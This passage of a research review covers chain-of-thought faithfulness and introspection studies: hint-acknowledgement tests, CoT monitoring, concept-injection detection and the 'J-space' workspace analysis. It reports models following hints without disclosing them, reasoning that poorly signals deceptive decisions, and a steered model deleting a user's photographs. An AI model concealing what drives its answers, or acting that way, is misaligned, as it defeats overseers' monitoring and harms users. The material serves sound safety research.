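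A model could get a high score by mentioning every hint it sees, whether or not the hint affected its answer. Before the reward training, the finetuned model blamed hints of the five new kinds only 3 per cent of the time when they had not affected its answer. Late in the reward training, it blamed the hint almost every time. This was usually accurate, because by then it was following nearly every hint, but blaming hints regardless of their effect does not show that the model can tell when one has influenced it.

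Researchers disagree on how to score a model that doesn't mention a hint when the hint had no effect on its answer. *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* found that models given a misleading hint kept their correct answer in 67 to 76 per cent of cases, and often did not mention the hint. The paper counts this omission as a fault, whereas Turpin and colleagues count it as correct.

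The improvement on new kinds of hint suggests that the untrained model was not simply unable to mention them. But the training may also have changed how the hints work. A model that writes "the professor prefers A" can base its answer on that sentence, as GPT-4 may have followed the rules it stated for Loo and colleagues. Researchers could test this by deleting the sentence and checking whether the model still gives the hinted answer.

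There is little evidence that models generally cannot report hints in a prompt. They leave out many hints that they could mention, partly because the task does not call for it. It is still unclear whether a model that does mention a hint has detected the hint's influence on its answer or has only noticed that the hint is a likely cause.

### Clues that take work to use

A model can follow a hint like "the answer is C" without writing out any reasoning, and METR argues that tests with such simple hints provide little evidence about more complicated behaviour. It replaced the multiple-choice questions with maths problems that the model had failed in all ten attempts, so a correct answer almost certainly came from the hint. It also made many of the hints harder to decode, including one that gave the answer in a programmer's note as the length of a phrase plus 4,002. METR then measured how often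 the model could decode each hint without written reasoning.

METR gave models clues that they could not use without writing out steps. In 21,272 such runs, it found only three in which the chain of thought plausibly neither showed the steps nor mentioned the clue. Even in those three, the model may have solved the problem without the clue.

This is a looser standard than the one Chen and colleagues used. Suppose the clue is "7 + 8 × 2", and the model writes that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2 and then adds 7. METR accepts this because it includes all the steps, even though the model gives a false account of where they came from. When METR asked only whether the model mentioned the clue, the models were unreliable even with complex clues. The result supports relying on a chain of thought to show a model's steps more than trusting what the model writes about its sources.

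METR also had another model, OpenAI's o3, judge whether an answer came from a clue. o3 was given the problem, the chain of thought and the answer, but not the clue. It correctly identified 99.3 per cent of the runs that used a clue and 96.2 per cent of those that did not. It did nearly as well with simple clues that the chain of thought never mentioned, presumably because a correct answer to a very hard problem looks suspicious without a worked solution. However, the runs with and without clues used different prompts and problems of different difficulty, which may have made them easier to tell apart. METR had also told the models firmly to use the clues, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet otherwise ignored many of them.

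Dhoot (2026), in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, ran a related test on 11 newer models, following earlier work by Emmons and colleagues on Gemini. With simple hints, every model gave the hinted answer, without mentioning the hint, more often than it gave that answer when there was no hint. The increase ranged from 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b to 38 for GPT-5.5. A complex hint might say that the answer is the letter (X + D) mod 4, counting A as 0. If X is 23 and D is 3, the sum is 26 and the remainder is 2, so the hint points to C. With complex hints, the increase was at most 5 points.

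Part of that drop may have occurred only because the models did not try to use the harder hints or could not decode them. Which hints count as simple also depends on the model. Most of the models needed written reasoning to multiply large numbers, but Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not. As models get better at silent reasoning, which Greenblatt measured with chains of facts, more hints will become simple for them. However, Dhoot found that models often wrote out the steps even when they did not need to. For every combination of model and type of complex hint, they left the hint unmentioned in less than 30 per cent of the cases where they followed it.

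### Newer scores and who does the scoring

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated Chen and colleagues' test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 7,161 of those cases (69.7 per cent). The acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained little of the difference.

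These scores are much higher than those from 2025. R1 scored 74.8 per cent, compared with 39 per cent in the original study. But the increase does not show that models have become more open, because Young's hints were more explicit, the provider may have updated the model, and the judge was probably more lenient.

The choice of judge matters a great deal. Young first had Claude Sonnet 4 decide whether the reasoning in each answer depended on the hint. Young also scored the same answers by searching for telltale phrases and passing the remaining cases to a panel of three models.

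| Hint | Mentioned, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Mentioned, according to phrases and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Metadata containing the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The answer an automatic grader expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer from unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor's opinion scores second-lowest in one column and highest in the other. A phrase such as "the professor said" is enough for the second method, even if the model then argues for the answer on other grounds. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young argues against treating a single percentage as an objective property of a model.

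Models mentioned unauthorised access more often than a professor's opinion, according to Claude's scoring. This fits poorly with the idea that models mainly hide what would look bad, though the hint about unauthorised access was also very conspicuous.

A user who sees only the final answer, as users normally do, will usually not learn about the hint. Young searched for keywords related to the hint and found them in about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young describes this as suppression, but the prompt asked the models only to select an answer, so they had little reason to discuss the hint in their final answers.

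Outside such tests, there is no planted hint or keyword to look for. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary benchmark questions too, though less of it in models trained to reason. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* gives an example from hiring. A candidate's ethnicity and gender affected how often a model wrote that the person was "too senior for a mid-level role", and whether it then added that seniority could be an advantage. Either remark is reasonable about a single candidate, so the bias shows up only across many evaluations.

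Even a long chain of thought can give little sign of the decision that follows. In *Think Before You Lie* (2026), Gemma 27B reasoned about whether to be honest or to deceive. Gemini 3 Flash then predicted the decision from that reasoning, using three slightly different prompts and with any explicit statement of the decision cut off. It correctly identified about 97 per cent of the honest decisions but only 53 per cent of the deceptive ones. The reasoning did carry information, since a prediction of deception would be right about 95 per cent of the time if the two decisions were equally common.

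## Reporting a change made inside the network

A model that mentions a hint in its prompt may be guessing the hint's effect, as anyone reading the prompt could. To test whether a model can observe its own state, experimenters have to change the network's activity without changing the text. In experiments published in October 2025, Lindsey added a steering vector for a concept to the activations of Claude models and asked whether they detected anything. The best models detected the change about a fifth of the time.

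### Injecting a concept

The main experiment used 50 random words. Lindsey made the vector for "bread", for example, by comparing the prompt "Tell me about bread" with the same prompt for other words. In a new prompt, Lindsey told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" into its network, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. Lindsey added the vector from just before this question until the end of the answer. Control trials used the same prompt without a vector.

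An answer counted as a success only if it was coherent, claimed to detect a thought, named the right concept, and made the claim before mentioning the concept. Without the last requirement, a model could succeed by writing "bread" for no apparent reason and then inferring the injection from its own text. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials at the best injection strength and layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the network. Opus 4 did similarly well, and the other Claude models did worse. None of the released models gave a false alarm in 100 control trials.

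Most trials failed, in several ways. After an injection of "ocean", Opus 4.1 answered, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." At high strengths, it often wrote about the injected concept without reporting an injection.

Lindsey sets four criteria for what the paper calls introspective awareness. The model's report must be accurate, it must depend causally on the state it describes, and that dependence must not run through text the model has already written. The model must also represent the state as its own before putting it into words. If an experimenter stimulates a model so that it tends to write "love" and then asks what it is thinking about, it might begin "I am thinking about" because of the question and add "love" because of the stimulation. The answer would be accurate, but the model would not have represented its own state first. Asking whether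 the model detects an injected thought makes this less likely, because making it more likely to write "love" does not in itself make it more likely to write "yes". Lindsey considers success on this question only indirect evidence that a model meets the fourth criterion.

To check whether the vectors simply made Opus 4.1 more likely to say yes, Lindsey injected them during unrelated questions to which the answer was no. The model did not say yes more often. The vectors might also have made the model likely to bring up the concept, with claiming an injected thought being the easiest way to do that. Lindsey therefore tried a prompt that invited the model to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing. The model still detected 18 per cent of 50 injections.

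When Lindsey left the explanation out of the prompt and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had detected the concept. Even in successful trials, Lindsey could verify only that the model had detected a concept and named it correctly. Opus 4.1 also described how the injected thoughts felt, but it may have made those details up.

### A disturbance without its content

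Lederman and Mahowald repeated the experiment on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 concepts. They argue in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* that the models detect that something has happened but not what it was. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported an injection in 4 to 54 per cent of its usable answers, but named the right concept in only 1 to 14 per cent. Its wrong guesses were "apple" 75 per cent of the time, and "apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21 per cent. A model with partial access to the content should instead make related mistakes, such as "flour" for "bread".

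The researchers think the models name the right concept mainly because the vector keeps pushing the models' text towards it. When they stopped adding the vector before Qwen began its answer, Qwen detected injections about as often as before. But for vectors in the middle and later layers, it mentioned the right concept less often than before. The timing also fits their account, since wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into the answer, while right ones took between 15 and 43 words on average, depending on the layer.

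Other controls suggest that the raw detection rates overstate how well models detect injections. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself. Lederman and Mahowald therefore concentrated on layers where it said yes more often about itself. Even there, at one setting, Qwen claimed 29 per cent of the time to feel as though it had hands, and agreed 16 per cent of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported its own injections more often than it made either of these claims, and Lederman and Mahowald take the difference as evidence of introspection. They compare the result to Nisbett and Wilson's view that people may sense that something has affected them and then make up what it was.

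### From a default "no" to a "yes"

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, looked for the parts of Gemma 3 27B that produce the detection. They used interpretable features much like those Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues used to trace Haiku's addition, and found two important kinds. "Gate" features push the answer towards "No" when nothing unusual is going on. The hundreds of thousands of "evidence carriers" each respond to a shift in a particular direction and weakly suppress the gates. An injection activates enough carriers to turn the gates off, which removes the default denial.

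To test this, the researchers reset the most important gates to the values they have without an injection. Detection fell from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent, but the model's ability to name the concept fell much less. When the researchers began its answer with a claim of detection and let it finish the sentence, it named the right concept 57.7 per cent of the time before the reset and 46.2 per cent after. Detection and naming therefore seem to use largely separate parts of the network, as Lederman and Mahowald had suggested.

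For pairs of easily detected concepts, Macar and colleagues moved the model's activations along the difference between the two concept vectors, in both directions. In 23.3 per cent of pairs, the model detected the change both ways. This makes it less likely that the change simply pushes the model towards answering "yes", because if detection depended on movement along a single direction, moving the activations the opposite way could not also trigger it.

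After its initial training on text, Gemma reported an injection about 40 per cent of the time whether or not there was one. It learned to tell the difference in later training. In OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developers released a version from each stage of training, reliable detection first appeared after preference training, which shows a model pairs of better and worse answers. Finetuning on good answers alone did not produce it.

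Later training may also reduce detection. At a lower injection strength, removing the direction associated with refusals raised Gemma's detection rate from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent and its false alarms from 0 to 7.3 per cent. A single trained vector raised detection of new concepts by about 75 percentage points with no false alarms. Macar and colleagues think the vector mostly made the model more assertive when there was something to report. If so, a low detection rate in a released model may partly reflect the model's tendency to deny having thoughts.

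In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) add a concept vector at one of ten labelled tokens, or at none, and ask the model to answer with the label or "none" rather than yes or no. Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B chose the right token 54, 44 and 66 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing among the ten. They correctly answered "none" in 89, 63 and 88 per cent of runs without an injection. The researchers kept only the concepts that each model located best, so these scores are higher than they would be for random concepts. Llama was also unreliable with some labels. When the labels were digits in shuffled order, it answered "none" in only 13 per cent of runs without an injection.

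In each model, a small group of attention heads affected whether the model reported a change, and one or two heads in a later layer helped select the position it reported. When Zou and colleagues redirected the later heads' attention to a different token, that token became the most common answer. The text was the same in every run, so the reports depended causally on signals inside the network.

### What detection leaves unproved

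In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel accept that models can detect injections but argue that this does not establish introspection.

The first premise is that introspection requires privileged access, meaning that a report has to depend on internal states in a way the input alone cannot explain. Lindsey's experiment meets this condition because the text is the same with and without the vector.

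The second premise is that introspection requires second-order computation, meaning that the report comes from a representation of another representation. Using an internal state is not enough. A model uses its activations when it labels a film review as negative, but nobody calls that introspection about its representation of sentiment. Similarly, a program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceeded a certain size might detect many injections, but it would only be applying a threshold.

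Accuracy cannot distinguish these two possibilities if both predict the same answers. In Lindsey's trials, the model's state was unusual exactly when its activations had been altered. Singh and colleagues therefore added a condition in which only the prompt pushes the model towards a concept. The prompt states that the model is obsessed with the concept and that everything the model wants to say relates to it.

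| Condition | Is the model's state unusual? | Did anyone alter its activations? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | No | No |
| Ordinary prompt with an injected vector | Yes | Yes |
| Prompt about an obsession | Probably | No |

A model that detects tampering should report it only in the second row, whereas one that detects anything unusual should also report it in the last row. Singh and colleagues found that four open models often mistook the obsession prompt for tampering. These included Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's pattern of few false alarms and a fair number of detections. When the researchers added "the prompt was manipulated" as a possible answer, Llama did little better than chance and chose injection too often, while Qwen tended to answer that nothing had happened.

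In the version with two possible answers, the mistake may have a more ordinary explanation. The prompt told the model that everything it wanted to say related to the concept, and the model could comply by claiming an injected thought about that concept. This explanation is weaker when the model can name the prompt as the cause instead.

The test also concerns whether a model knows the source of a state, which is different from knowing about the state. A person may notice a sudden low mood without knowing whether a drug or a remark caused it. Singh and colleagues make a similar point, and add that a model could pass their test without any second-order representation. They conclude only that success in Lindsey's experiment is compatible with a general sensitivity to anything irregular. They could not test the Claude models, whose weights are not public.

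### Labels that the input gives away

Singh and colleagues also re-examined a study in which even privileged access is in doubt. Ji-An and colleagues (2025) recorded a model's activations on sentences such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried" and divided the sentences into two groups by where their activations fell along a chosen direction. The model then saw some of the sentences with their group labels and had to label new ones. Because the labels came from the model's own activations, success seemed to show that the model had access to them.

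One kind of direction came from a classifier that separated ethical violations from acceptable behaviour, so a model could predict the labels by judging the ethics of each sentence. When Singh and colleagues trained the classifier on shuffled ethics labels, the direction no longer had this meaning, and the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always choosing the more common label.

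The other kind of direction was the one along which the activations varied most. For this kind, Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the network's initial encoding of the words, before any layer had processed them. Using only the input, these classifiers predicted the labels at least as well as the model did.

They found the same problem in work by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026), where a model had to report how strongly its activations favoured a fact, or a false claim that contradicted it. Gemma 3 27B picked the correct category out of three 48 per cent of the time for the fact and 42 per cent for the false claim. Classifiers that saw only two words, such as "France" and "Rome", scored higher, at 57 and 50 per cent.

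Models can succeed on these tasks without privileged access, so their success is not evidence that they have it. However, these results do not prove that the models relied on the same clues as the classifiers. The shuffled labels may also have produced a direction too arbitrary for a model to report, even if the model could report more natural states.

### A model compared with a well-informed outsider

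Another test of privileged access compares how well a model predicts its own behaviour with how well a second model predicts it from the same information. Binder and colleagues (2024) finetuned one model to predict properties of its own answers, and trained a second model on the first model's answers to make the same predictions. The first model's predictions were more accurate.

The advantage is evidence of privileged access, but it need not involve second-order computation. Suppose a model is asked whether, if told to name an animal, it would choose one whose name has more than five letters. The model could compute its answer, "elephant", without writing it, and then count the letters. An outsider could not get "elephant" from the prompt, but the model only has to answer an ordinary question and inspect the result. Binder and colleagues note that their models could have succeeded by this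 kind of self-simulation.

How much access a model seems to have also depends on the outsider it is compared with. Song, Lederman and colleagues require a self-report to be more reliable than any report an outsider could produce with equal or less computation. Models showed no advantage over similar models when they judged grammar. GPT-4o reported feature weights that nobody could have learned from the prompt, but an outsider could have estimated them by watching it make enough choices.

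*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* found that models also explain their own internals better than other models explain them. Singh and colleagues attribute this to the architecture, since a model already processes its own activations, whereas another model first has to learn what they mean. This advantage would make a model a good interpreter of its own activations, but it would not show that the model has a separate process for monitoring them.

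### Changes that go unreported

Ferrara's masked-introspection benchmark of August 2026, in which eight open models could not tell when their activations had been altered, applied stricter controls than earlier work. Each altered run had a matching sham run with no alteration. In other runs, Ferrara made a random change intended to disturb the output by the same amount. An outside observer, which was an unaltered copy of the same model, saw only the visible text. The main score compares altered runs with sham runs:

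AUROC = P(altered run scores higher) + ½ P(the scores are equal)

A model that always gives the same answer, whether "nothing changed" or "something changed", scores 0.5. Over 11,216 pairs of runs from two models, the score was 0.5007.

Two of the controls did not work as planned. The random change had the intended effect on only one of the two models for which Ferrara tried to match it, and in the main test the observer saw only the task, with no answer to read. Neither problem can explain why the models failed to separate altered runs from sham runs. Qwen2.5-7B always answered that nothing had changed, but it was less confident in that answer after an alteration, so its confidence did carry some information, with a score of 0.647.

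Several differences could explain why Lindsey's models did better. Ferrara's models had at most 15 billion parameters, and the changes made to them did not correspond to known concepts. Lindsey had found that random vectors were harder to detect, with Opus 4.1 noticing only 9 of 100 even at a much higher strength. The prompt may matter too. Macar and colleagues cite an experiment by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues in which a Qwen model's detection rate rose from 0.3 to 39.9 per cent when the prompt explained how introspection might work in a network. A failure with one prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model cannot detect a change.

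*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (Ferrara, 2026) later tested a state with known effects on behaviour by adding a vector that separates descriptions of pain from descriptions of fear, sadness and other states. The models did neutral tasks with the vector present, then chose what had changed from a list of pain, sadness, fear, a non-emotional push and nothing. Qwen2.5-32B never chose pain in 2,880 trials with an added vector. Ferrara tested the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models in 36 combinations of model, question wording and vector strength, and they never chose pain in 35 of these. In the other combination, the model chose pain in 4 of 120 trials, compared with 3 of 120 when it saw its altered answer but the vector was no longer present.

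The state strongly affected the model's choices. When Qwen2.5-32B had to choose between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, it deleted the photographs in 80 to 83 per cent of trials with the pain vector, and in 16 to 29 per cent with a sadness vector. At the point where the model began its report, a probe could tell pain from sadness with at least 98 per cent accuracy. After training, the smaller models reported the state correctly on every new task. Leaving the vector in place while the models answered hardly helped them name pain. They did so in at most 1.9 per cent of trials at roughly the strength used in the original work on the pain vector.

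"Pain" may be the wrong word for this state. When Ferrara had a model complete sentences beginning "I feel:", the vector led it to produce words such as "guilty" and "worthless" but none for physical pain, so a model might have had little reason to choose "pain" from the list. But the unmodified models nearly always answered that nothing had changed, which was wrong regardless of what the state is called.

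In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) measured how early in training a probe can detect a change in a model's activations and how early the model can report it. They disturbed the activations at one of nine numbered sentences and asked OLMo 3 32B which sentence it was. Early in training, after 8.4 billion tokens, a probe identified the right sentence 98.3 per cent of the time, while the model did no better than chance (11.1 per cent). In the released base model, a probe was right 99.1 per cent of the time and the model 89.6 per cent. Before any training, when the weights were random, a probe was right 37.2 per cent of the time.

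A strong disturbance evidently leaves a trace that is easy to read because of how the network passes information along. Reporting where the disturbance occurred is therefore easier than it may seem, and a model that can do this may still be unable to report how it solved a problem. The scores also depended heavily on the set-up. When the researchers disturbed layer 6 instead of layer 0, the released model's accuracy dropped from 89.6 to 37.7 per cent.

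### Training a model to report its own routing

Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, trained models to report on states that, unlike injected vectors, occur in normal use. Many current models have layers made up of separate sub-networks called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. Geiping asked models questions such as which expert the router in layer 17 had ranked highest for the word "cat". One of the models has 256 experts in each layer, so a random guess would have a 1 in 256 chance of being right.

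Training changes the router's choices, so correct answers written in advance would go out of date. Geiping took each correct answer from the same forward pass used for training. The models learned to answer many of the questions, including in ordinary conversation, but did not learn to report how much weight the leading expert had received.

To see whether the reports followed the router's actual choice, Geiping looked at near ties between two experts. In these cases, rounding differences can make one expert win when the computer processes a text alone and the other win when it processes the same text together with others. The model usually named one of the two experts, but it could only guess which had won. It might have been estimating the router's choice from other information in the network, or reading the choice without enough precision.

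Geiping compares the trained ability to proprioception, the sense of where one's limbs are, and distinguishes it from introspection because its reports can be checked. The router's choice exists whether or not the model reports it, and anyone with full access to the network can look it up. Even accurate reports can rely on information that merely accompanies the internal signal, according to a study by Tang and colleagues (2026) that Rubin and colleagues cite. Training with deliberate changes to the signal made the models rely less on such information.

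### The functional reply, and evidence that could decide

Defenders can reply that Singh and colleagues define "introspection" too strictly. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comşa and Shanahan count a report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links the state to the report. They do not require direct access to the state, partly because people may come to know their own minds by the same reasoning they apply to others. In response to the objection about irregularity, Zou and colleagues hold that detecting an internal change is a form of introspection, provided that the report depends on the change through an internal route and does not simply translate it into an answer.

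Singh and colleagues accept that the researchers they criticise define introspection functionally, but object to the stronger claim that a phrase like "introspective awareness" suggests. This part of the dispute is about wording, and the functional definition is good enough for asking whether a report carries information about an internal state. But meeting that definition for one state is weak evidence that a model will be right about others. A model that detects disturbances may still misdescribe how it adds, and the models that failed to report the pain vector did so even though it had changed their behaviour.

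Experiments could help answer the remaining question of whether a model represents its own processing. Singh and colleagues suggest that such a representation should respond to several kinds of abnormal processing, and that other parts of the network should use it, for example to make an answer more cautious. The representation should also be distinguishable from simpler cues. A detector of large activations would give false alarms when activations are large for ordinary reasons, and would miss tampering that leaves their size unchanged.

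The circuit that Macar and colleagues found partly fits this, since it responds to shifts in many directions. But many of its gates are also active when the model answers no to ordinary questions, so they may belong to a general mechanism for answering no. Researchers could give Gemma the obsession prompt and check whether it silences the same gates as an injection does. If so, the circuit probably detects irregularity of any kind. They could also disturb the network during ordinary questions, without mentioning injections, and see whether the model hedges more when the disturbance makes its answers less reliable. Qwen2.5-7B's lower confidence after an alteration might be an early sign that the model detects a disturbance and hedges in response, but the alteration could also have lowered its confidence directly.

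## Which internal states a model can put into words

Ferrara's probes distinguished pain from sadness in models that nearly always answered that nothing had changed. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) offer a possible explanation for such gaps between what probes detect and what models report. They argue that Claude models can report, control and flexibly reason with only a small part of their internal activity, and that most processing happens outside that part.

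The study takes its central idea from global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the theory in neuroscience, explain it in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). In this theory, the brain has many specialised processors, such as those for vision and movement, that work in parallel and mostly on their own. When a piece of information enters a shared workspace, the brain broadcasts it to all of them, and the person can then talk about it, keep it in mind or use it in a new task. The workspace holds very little at once, so pieces of information compete to enter it. Gurnee and colleagues study "conscious access" in this functional sense and take no position on whether models feel anything.

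### From activations to a list of words

Gurnee and colleagues look for reportable states with a method they call the Jacobian lens. It starts from the activations at one layer and one token. The researchers calculate how a tiny change in each of these numbers would alter the last layer, both at that token and at every later one, and average the results over a thousand texts:

*J*(ℓ) = average of ∂*h*(final, *t*′) / ∂*h*(ℓ, *t*), over all texts and all pairs of tokens with *t*′ ≥ *t*

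Here *h*(ℓ, *t*) stands for the activations at layer ℓ and token *t*, and *h*(final, *t*′) for the last layer's activations at the same or a later token *t*′. The fraction is a table of derivatives, each giving the change in one number of the last layer per unit change in one number of layer ℓ. Each layer has one averaged table, *J*(ℓ).

To read an activation, the researchers multiply it by this table and apply the model's own final step, which turns activations into words:

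readout = softmax(*W* · norm(*J*(ℓ) · *h*(ℓ, *t*)))

"Norm" rescales the list of numbers, *W* is the table the model uses to score every token in its vocabulary, and "softmax" turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The tokens with the highest values are the ones this activation would, on average, make the model more likely to say now or later.

The average matters because a concept can affect the output in many ways. If a prompt tells the model to answer "yes" when an animal is a spider, a stronger representation of spiders makes "yes" more likely. In a question about legs, it makes "eight" more likely. Over a thousand varied texts, each of these specific effects contributes little to the average, and the general tendency to say "spider" stands out.

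In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told to copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while working out 3² − 2. The sentence it wrote included none of the arithmetic. The researchers read the lens at the token "ook" in "crookedly". The top words included "arithmetic" and "math", then "nine" in later layers, and then "seven". In the last few layers, the readout changed to "edly", the token the model was about to write.

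The lens gives every token in the vocabulary its own direction at each layer. Gurnee and colleagues define J-space as everything they can build by adding together a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. At any moment, J-space accounts for less than 10 per cent of the variation in the activations.

### Report, control and reasoning

The lens picks out words a model may say, so its findings are bound to have some connection with what the model can report. It is more informative to ask whether the rest of the activations can also support a report. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, the lens showed "Soccer" just before the model named it. When they swapped the soccer direction for the rugby direction, the model answered "Rugby".

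The researchers then recorded fuller representations of many concepts and split each into its J-space part and the remainder. The J-space part held only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance. Swapping this part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for a swap of the same size in the remainder. When they also held the J-space fixed, so that the concept could not re-enter it in later layers, swapping the remainder had no effect. Tests with planted concepts gave a similar result.

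The evidence for deliberate control is weaker. The lens showed "orange" when the model was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence, and such concepts almost never appeared without a prompt about them. But mentioning a concept in the prompt worked nearly as well as telling the model to concentrate on it. Telling the model not to think about the concept hardly reduced its presence below the level produced by a mention. Only calling the concept irrelevant to the task clearly reduced it further, which is the best evidence that instructions can weaken these representations as well as strengthen them.

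To test reasoning, Gurnee and colleagues used questions with an unstated middle step, such as the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The lens showed "spider", and replacing it with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, these swaps produced the intended answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent in Haiku 4.5. Swapping the middle step took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answer. The two swaps should have taken effect in the same layers if the spider direction worked only because it contained some of the direction for "8".

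One representation can also serve several tasks. The same swap of "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Across 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 swaps gave the intended answer at normal strength and 101 did at double strength. Country swaps worked most often, in 42 out of 48 trials, while none of the 48 number swaps worked at normal strength.

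When Sonnet 4.5 worked through a longer calculation, (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens found 21, 42, 49 and the word "doubled" in the J-space. Replacing "doubled" with "tripled" changed the answer from 49 to 70, but replacing the 4 or the 17 had essentially no effect. The first addition therefore seems to have happened outside the J-space, with only its result appearing there. A model built this way might be able to report that it had reached 21, but not how.

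That would fit Haiku's false account of how it added 36 and 59. Dehaene and Naccache make the same connection, though they say the evidence is still thin. Gurnee and colleagues did not ask the model how it had calculated, and the failed number swaps suggest that the lens may read numbers badly. The lens can also find "doubled" more easily than "add seven", which has no one-word name. Applying the lens to Ryd's lookup models would show whether they represent the difference between the two numbers, and whether "subtract" appears as well.

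### What survives when this part is suppressed

If most skills run outside the J-space, changing the J-space should alter what a model says about a skill but leave the skill intact. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with eight passages whose language was obvious but never named. While the model read a question about the passage, they replaced the direction for the true language with the direction for another language.

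| Task for a Spanish passage | Normal answer | After swapping "Spanish" for "French" |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language partway (it does) | Yes | Yes |

The answers to the first three questions changed to match the swap on essentially every trial, while the swap had little effect on the last two tasks. "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in all the tasks, so its presence there did not show that the model was using it.

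The swap covered only the tokens of the question, so the model might have continued in Spanish by using the unaltered passage. A second experiment avoided this problem by changing every token. The model read 11 passages with lines of similar length and did one of three tasks: continue the text, which requires breaking lines at the right width; state how many characters a line contained; or give the first letter of that number.

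For one passage, the model correctly answered "46" and "F". When the researchers replaced numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties, the answers became "65" and "S", but the line breaks stayed where they were. The lens showed no numbers during ordinary continuation, only when the question required them. The skill therefore used a count that the model was not representing in words, though the model could state the count when asked. Failing to mention something during a task is weak evidence that a model could not report it.

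Grammar showed the same pattern. When the model had to predict the next word of a sentence that called for an adjective, it chose "unacceptable", but neither "adjective" nor "adj" appeared in the lens. When a question placed before the same text asked for the part of speech, "adjective" appeared at three positions and the model answered correctly. The question's position may matter, because a question that comes after the text cannot change the activations the model has already computed for the text, so the model would have to work out the grammatical label while reading the question.

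Gurnee and colleagues also suppressed the J-space more broadly by removing the ten most active lens directions at every token across a band of layers, except those for words the intact model was likely to say next. Under the heaviest suppression, Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on two-step questions fell from almost perfect to near zero. It also dropped well below an intact Haiku 4.5 at summarising, translating, completing analogies, answering trivia questions, decoding a simple cipher and writing sonnets. Its performance on maths problems fell much less when it could write out its steps, which let it keep intermediate results in the text.

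Five tasks were essentially unaffected: answering multiple-choice exam questions, finding the odd one out, copying an answer from a passage, classifying sentiment, and judging whether a sentence is acceptable English. Most next-word predictions in ordinary text also changed little. When they changed, the model tended to lose something it had inferred from context, such as the nationality of the botanist behind a plant's name.

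The researchers interpret these results as a division between automatic and flexible processing. But the five tasks the model could still do all let it choose from given options or copy its answer, whereas the tasks it failed required it to produce one. The suppression may have impaired the model's ability to produce answers more than its flexible processing. The Spanish experiment is better evidence for the researchers' interpretation, because continuing a passage also requires the model to produce text, and the suppression did not affect it.

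Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a plain-language summary, lists recalling simple facts among the abilities that do not involve the J-space. That is too simple, given the poor trivia scores. Gurnee and colleagues admit that they cannot predict which tasks will need the J-space. They suggest that "automatic" could be defined as whatever a model can do without it, but then the claim that automatic tasks do not need it would be true by definition.

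Suppression also changed how models described their own experience. Their answers stayed fluent but became flat and mechanical, much more than after other disturbances of the same size. Their descriptions of an imagined person waiting for bad news changed in the same way. This result does not show that the models were observing their own states, because the J-space evidently supports a way of writing about anyone's experience.

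### Training a reflection that nobody asks for

If a model reasons with representations of things it might say, changing what it would say if interrupted should change what it does when it isn't interrupted. Gurnee and colleagues tested this prediction with a method they call counterfactual reflection training. They had Haiku 4.5 begin thousands of tasks, stopped each at a random point and added a question, such as what the most honest next step would be. The model wrote a reflection using 20 principles from Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave. The researchers then removed the principles and finetuned the model to produce the same reflection from only the task and question.

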